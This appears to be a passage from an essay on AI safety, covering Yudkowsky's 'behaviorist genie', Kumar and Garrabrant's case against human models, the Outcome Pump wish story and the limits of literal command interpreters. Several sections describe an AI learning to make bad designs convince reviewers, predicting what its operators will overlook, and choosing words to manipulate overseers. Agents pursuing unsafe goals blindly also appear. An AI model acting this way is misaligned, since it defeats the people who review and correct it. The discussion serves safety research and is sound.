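A language model that answers "Can you suggest some changes?" with a list may still represent in some detail what the programmer wants. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie would restrict that representation. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and "behaviorist" refers to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who preferred not to discuss what goes on inside people's heads. The entry *Behaviorist genie* in the online reference work Arbital describes an AI that may know any amount about materials and machines but may model minds only with an approved class of models. The restriction should make the AI less likely to deceive or manipulate its programmers, to simulate people in such detail that the simulations can suffer, to improve itself,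 or to reason about distant and possibly hostile superintelligences.

Arbital suggests that the approved class might include a fuller model of some of the programmers' intentions, provided that the AI could not use it to manipulate them. The Toronto clerk program's two possible goals for a passenger would probably qualify, as would Davidson and Kaplan's graph of what a user had seen in a database. Most of the old interpreters modelled their users even less, so they worked under a stricter limit than Yudkowsky proposes, though they were far weaker machines.

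The entry describes two ways to build such an AI. In the first, the AI can modify itself, and it has to notice when a problem is starting to involve minds and switch to the approved models. This is difficult because people affect so many things. Forecasting traffic, for example, requires predicting what drivers will do. In the second, the AI uses only algorithms that its designers understand, cannot improve itself, and never gets much ability to model people. SHRDLU and LUNAR were of the second type. With a powerful AI, however, people might have to approve each new subject it proposed to model, and at one proposal a second they would have 86,400 to check every day.

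Yudkowsky concedes that the restriction is very severe. It blocks several obvious ways for an AI to learn what people value, even when its command is limited. It also leaves most of the other work undone, such as making an AI that lets people correct it. He still counts the genie among the few ideas for limiting an AI that might make it safer while leaving it able to achieve something important.

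Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought the idea didn't deserve much attention yet because it was unlikely to matter. He doubted that people would give up so much usefulness for safety unless the world became very well coordinated and every reasonable alternative had failed. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. A defender could answer that engineers often add safeguards against faults they have failed to find, but this supports the restriction only as an extra precaution.

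### Checking a system that knows its judges

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that safety researchers should put more effort into AI that works without models of people. Their main reason was that people have to judge what an AI produces.

Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and reviewers find the designs sensible. If the AI has learned nothing about people, a design that looks good to reviewers is probably good. But if it has learned what reviewers approve of, the design may look good for that reason alone. For illustration, say a fifth of the AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 69% chance of being good. If the AI learns to make bad designs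 as convincing as good ones, reviewers approve 90% of both, and the chance falls to 20%, the same as for a design nobody has reviewed.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject. They admit that keeping people out of the AI's models would not remove the problem, because developers who reject flawed designs and adjust the program may eventually arrive at a version that fools them. But this selection by developers happens once per version, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect it to matter less than having an AI take the reviewers into account throughout its own search.

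In one small example, a program gained points on the BIRD database questions by making the same mistake as the people who wrote the reference answers. It did not need a model of any particular speaker to do this. Kumar and Garrabrant's term "human models" includes anything a system learns from human approval or behaviour, so it also covers many learned conventions.

Their other main worry is about bugs. If a programming error reversed an AI's objective, the result would be worse if the AI had been built to satisfy human preferences than if it had been built to solve puzzles. An AI with an accurate psychological model of its operators could also predict which of its activities they would overlook.

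Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models has drawbacks. A transit system is for people, so nobody can state the task without including something about them. Written objectives usually leave out things that people care about, which is why researchers want machines to work out more of the task for themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "Do What I Mean", the name of Teitelman's program. For some work, the best method may be to copy how people think. They do not claim that their arguments are decisive, but they suggest deciding early whether to model people, since it is worth doing very well or not at all.

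Each yes-or-no fact about what a user wants can at best halve the number of acceptable behaviours, so picking out one behaviour from a million takes about 20 such facts. In the old database interfaces, the designer supplied most of these facts by deciding what the tables contained and what each word could refer to. An AI that doesn't model people also needs someone to supply them, and an open-ended task requires many more than listing moon rocks does.

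*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation in which Garrabrant defended the idea to Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Garrabrant thought overseers might, after decades of work, learn to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he had almost no hope that they could distinguish an AI that models people for a legitimate purpose from one that is trying to manipulate them.

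Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and his main objection was that a developer who wants to avoid human models has to give up a form of it that could make the AI much safer. If people give an AI feedback on its reasoning as well as its results, it is likely to learn about people in order to satisfy them. Shah also thought a plan with very little human modelling was much less likely to succeed.

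Garrabrant put only a small probability on AI that does not model people being useful enough to save the world, but he thought that was enough reason to work on a neglected approach. Shah disagreed with him but still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He expected the amount of human modelling to depend mostly on the task.

### The mother in the burning building

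Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a man in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so he identifies his mother with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck, which would also have got her out of the building.

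This is an extreme purpose failure, in the terms used for the command interpreters. The device does what the man specified, but he specified distance when he wanted his mother alive and well. He would also prefer her not to be burned or terrified, and he would accept the loss of the family dog but perhaps not of a stranger. Yudkowsky concludes that no list of exceptions will be long enough, and that a wish is safe only if the genie shares all the standards the speaker would use to judge the result.

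How badly a device like this behaves depends on how hard it pushes towards a high score. If an outcome *o* has an ordinary probability *p*(*o*), and the device resets time with probability *r*(*o*) when *o* occurs, the probability that *o* is the final outcome is

$$P(o)\propto p(o)\,\big(1-r(o)\big)$$

In Yudkowsky's example, a fair coin has a 99% chance of a reset after heads and 1% after tails, which makes the odds 99 to 1 in favour of tails. If firefighters have a one in ten chance of carrying the mother 30 metres away, and an explosion that would throw her 300 metres has a one in a million chance, rescue starts out 100,000 times as probable as the explosion. If the device is ten times as likely to keep an outcome when the distance is ten times as great, rescue is still 10,000 times as probable. The explosion becomes more likely than rescue only if the device favours the extra distance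 by a factor of more than 100,000.

Readers of the essay have raised this objection, and it is a good one against the claim that no wish is safe with such a device. But it does not apply to a planner that searches for the highest score, which ignores how common each outcome normally is.

Yudkowsky later described safeguards that support the objection. They come from a long story of his, partly about a world that has worked out how it would build a limited AI in an emergency, as *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* explains. In the passage reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, the AI looks for an adequate solution instead of the best one, prefers ordinary methods to strange ones, and avoids side effects that most other solutions would not have. The same list includes not modelling other minds in detail. An AI that followed these principles might well wait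 for the firefighters without representing anything about the man in the wheelchair. But according to the passage, nobody has a good mathematical definition of a side effect. If the AI simply minimised its effects, it might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure he died anyway.

A model of the speaker helps only if the system also uses it to choose what to do. In the burning building story, an AI in place of the device could predict exactly how the man would feel about the explosion and cause it anyway, if its objective were still to increase the distance. The story is therefore not proof that an AI needs a better model of the speaker. Yudkowsky rejects a similar reading in a 2024 preface, where he says that the device is not an AI and denies having argued that a superintelligence would fail to predict or understand what people value. His point concerns how much an AI would have to care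 about.

### Does brittleness show that a program needs to model its user?

The old interpreters broke down often, apparently more because of limited coverage and ambiguous language than because they were missing something essential about people. Coverage and ambiguity account for most of the language failures in the White Plains log and among the errors that Liang and colleagues sorted by cause. Most of these problems called for more words and rules, better examples or a more reliable parser.

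Knowing a speaker's goal can make up for missing grammar, so the division is not quite so strict. The Toronto clerk program, for instance, could interpret a passenger's question that had no verb. If TQA had known that a planner was looking for somewhere to direct motorists during a petrol shortage, it might have guessed the meaning of an unknown word for a gas station. But adding the word to the dictionary would have taken less work and would have worked for every planner.

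A better argument for needing a speaker model is that coverage failures hide purpose failures, since a program that cannot parse a request cannot carry it out in an unwanted way. Most of the tests also didn't measure whether correct answers were useful. Now that language models have removed most of the vocabulary problem, purpose failures could make up a larger share of failures even if their number stays the same. If 30 of every 100 requests fail for lack of words or grammar and 3 for lack of insight into the user, purpose failures are 3 of 33, or about a tenth. If coverage failures then fall to 3, purpose failures make up half.

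Direct comparisons are more informative than the old failure rates. CLIPS, which infers the speaker's goals, gave much better help than a literal robot, and people who think speaker models are necessary can reasonably cite it. The result shows that inferring goals can be very useful, but not that it is necessary, because the literal robot could not ask questions.

### Were the old programs safe because they were literal?

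No one seems to have been hurt by a command interpreter, and the best-known story of damage involves DWIM, which departed from what the user had typed. A defender of literal systems could add that a program is easier to predict when it follows commands literally. If it gets something wrong, the user can usually find the reason in her own command.

But other features of these programs are enough to explain why they did so little harm. SHRDLU could only move toy blocks on a screen. Most of the database interfaces could only read records, and the researchers who let users change data in English soon found cases like the one in which Smith got a new manager. Many programs also stopped when they could not interpret a request, as SHRDLU did over "the pyramid" and PRECISE did whenever it found no valid reading.

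They also considered very few ways to carry out a command. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a million satisfies the words of a command in some disastrous way and scores higher than any ordinary plan. A program that examines 100 plans has a one in 10,000 chance of finding such a plan. A program that examines ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. The same literal interpretation is therefore much more dangerous in the second program. The robot controllers of Kress-Gazit and colleagues come closest to this second kind, because their method takes account of every event that the user's assumptions allow. They were also the programs that most reliably satisfied a formula, whether or not it matched what the user wanted.

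Recent programs that operate a computer for their users can take far more actions. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine leading models on 90 tasks designed to reveal "blind goal-directedness", its term for pursuing a goal even when it is unsafe or cannot be achieved. Rates of this behaviour were high throughout. Smaller models appeared safer, but only because they were less capable. Telling the models to consider the context or reflect on their actions helped to a limited extent.

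If the same is true of the old interpreters, their safety record would not carry over to a more capable but equally literal program. The comparison is limited, though, because these models learned from human text and may represent a good deal about their users, so they are not literal interpreters in the sense that SHRDLU was. They are better evidence for the point in Yudkowsky's preface that a system can have information about what people want without acting on it.

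Defenders of the proposal are still right that limits on what a program can do are safety measures, and that a designer can choose them deliberately. But these limits are harder to keep in a behaviorist genie, which is supposed to be powerful enough to achieve something important.

### Conventions in place of a model

The most promising lesson for designers who want to avoid modelling people is that they can put knowledge of people into a system beforehand. Winograd did this by hand for a single table of blocks, deciding, for example, what "pick up your toys" should mean. Later parsers learned such conventions from a few hundred examples. Language models now follow conventions about almost any subject, including conventions that no engineer thought of, so by this measure the approach has scaled very well.

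Language models scaled by learning from enormous amounts of human writing, so nobody can rule out that they also model the person typing. Kumar and Garrabrant say that an AI is more likely to develop human models unintentionally when it is trained on human text and video than when it is trained in a computer-generated virtual environment. But an AI trained in such an environment would not know what people mean by "pick up your toys", so someone would have to add the conventions by hand, as in the 1970s.

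One possible compromise uses the old division between parser and executor. A language model, which has learned a great deal about people, translates the command into a short formal specification, and a separate planner that has learned only about materials and machines works out how to satisfy it. The story about the limited AI contains a similar principle, that an AI should not reason about its operators while designing a tool for moving molecules. Some robot systems already have roughly this structure, with a language model writing a temporal-logic formula and another program building the controller.

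This arrangement would keep most information about people away from the component that searches for plans, and people could read the specification before the planner received it. The translator would still contain a model of people, so the complete system would only partly satisfy Kumar and Garrabrant. The planner would also be as literal as the Outcome Pump. The translator could use conventions about language to work out that "my mother" refers to a particular woman and "out" means outside the walls, but those conventions don't include a requirement that she be alive when she gets there. The planner would take that requirement into account only if the translator included it in the specification.

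Conventions also describe only what people usually mean. A convention that worked perfectly for Pia failed with Literal Lisa's careless instructions, and others might fail with a child or a foreigner. A program that stacks blocks would then build a wrong stack. A powerful planner might carry out a misunderstood command before anyone noticed that the speaker was unusual.

### What is left for the person to do

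A designer can make a system safer without having it infer what its users want, but most of the available methods give the users more work.

Limiting the system to a small set of actions is the most dependable method, because it works even when the system misunderstands completely. A database interface that can only read records cannot delete any. But someone has to choose the actions in advance, and users have to do everything else themselves. Yudkowsky's story includes a similar suggestion, that operators carry out especially important steps themselves wherever this would not slow the AI down too much. The operators must understand those steps well enough to do them.

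Refusal is nearly as simple. A program that stops when it finds no reading of an instruction, or too many, leaves the user to reword it or get the job done another way. Refusal also works only when the program can detect the problem. It would not have stopped the Outcome Pump, because the instruction was clear and the outcome was possible.

Paraphrase and confirmation depend on the user's attention. Suppose a robot asks for approval before every action, and one action in a thousand is harmful. The supervisor has to approve 999 harmless actions for each one she needs to stop, and she may well start approving them without looking. Even a careful supervisor would learn nothing from a paraphrase such as "Move the woman in this photograph away from the building", because that is what the man wanted to say. She would have to see the plan itself, including the gas main.

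People could follow any plan SHRDLU made, because each plan was only a few moves with blocks. A plan for a new industrial process might be too complicated for anyone to follow, so the AI would have to explain it. The passage from Yudkowsky's story describes this as an obvious danger, because an AI that chooses its words to make the operators feel that they understand is close to one that manipulates them. TQA avoided the problem because it produced its paraphrases by fixed rules that took no account of how the planner would react. The alternative favored in the passage is an AI that reasons in concepts close to the operators' own, so that they can inspect its reasoning directly.

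A system can get the missing information by asking questions instead of guessing, and the questions are often worth asking. But the user has to be available and know the answer, and the system has to know what to ask about. A forklift can follow a rule to ask before moving anything not named in the command because a warehouse has a limited number of pallets. In the burning building, every plan changes thousands of things that the man did not mention, from the position of the furniture to the state of the gas main. To ask about the gas main and not the furniture, a system needs to know which changes people care about, and if it isn't allowed to work that out for itself, its designers have to tell it.
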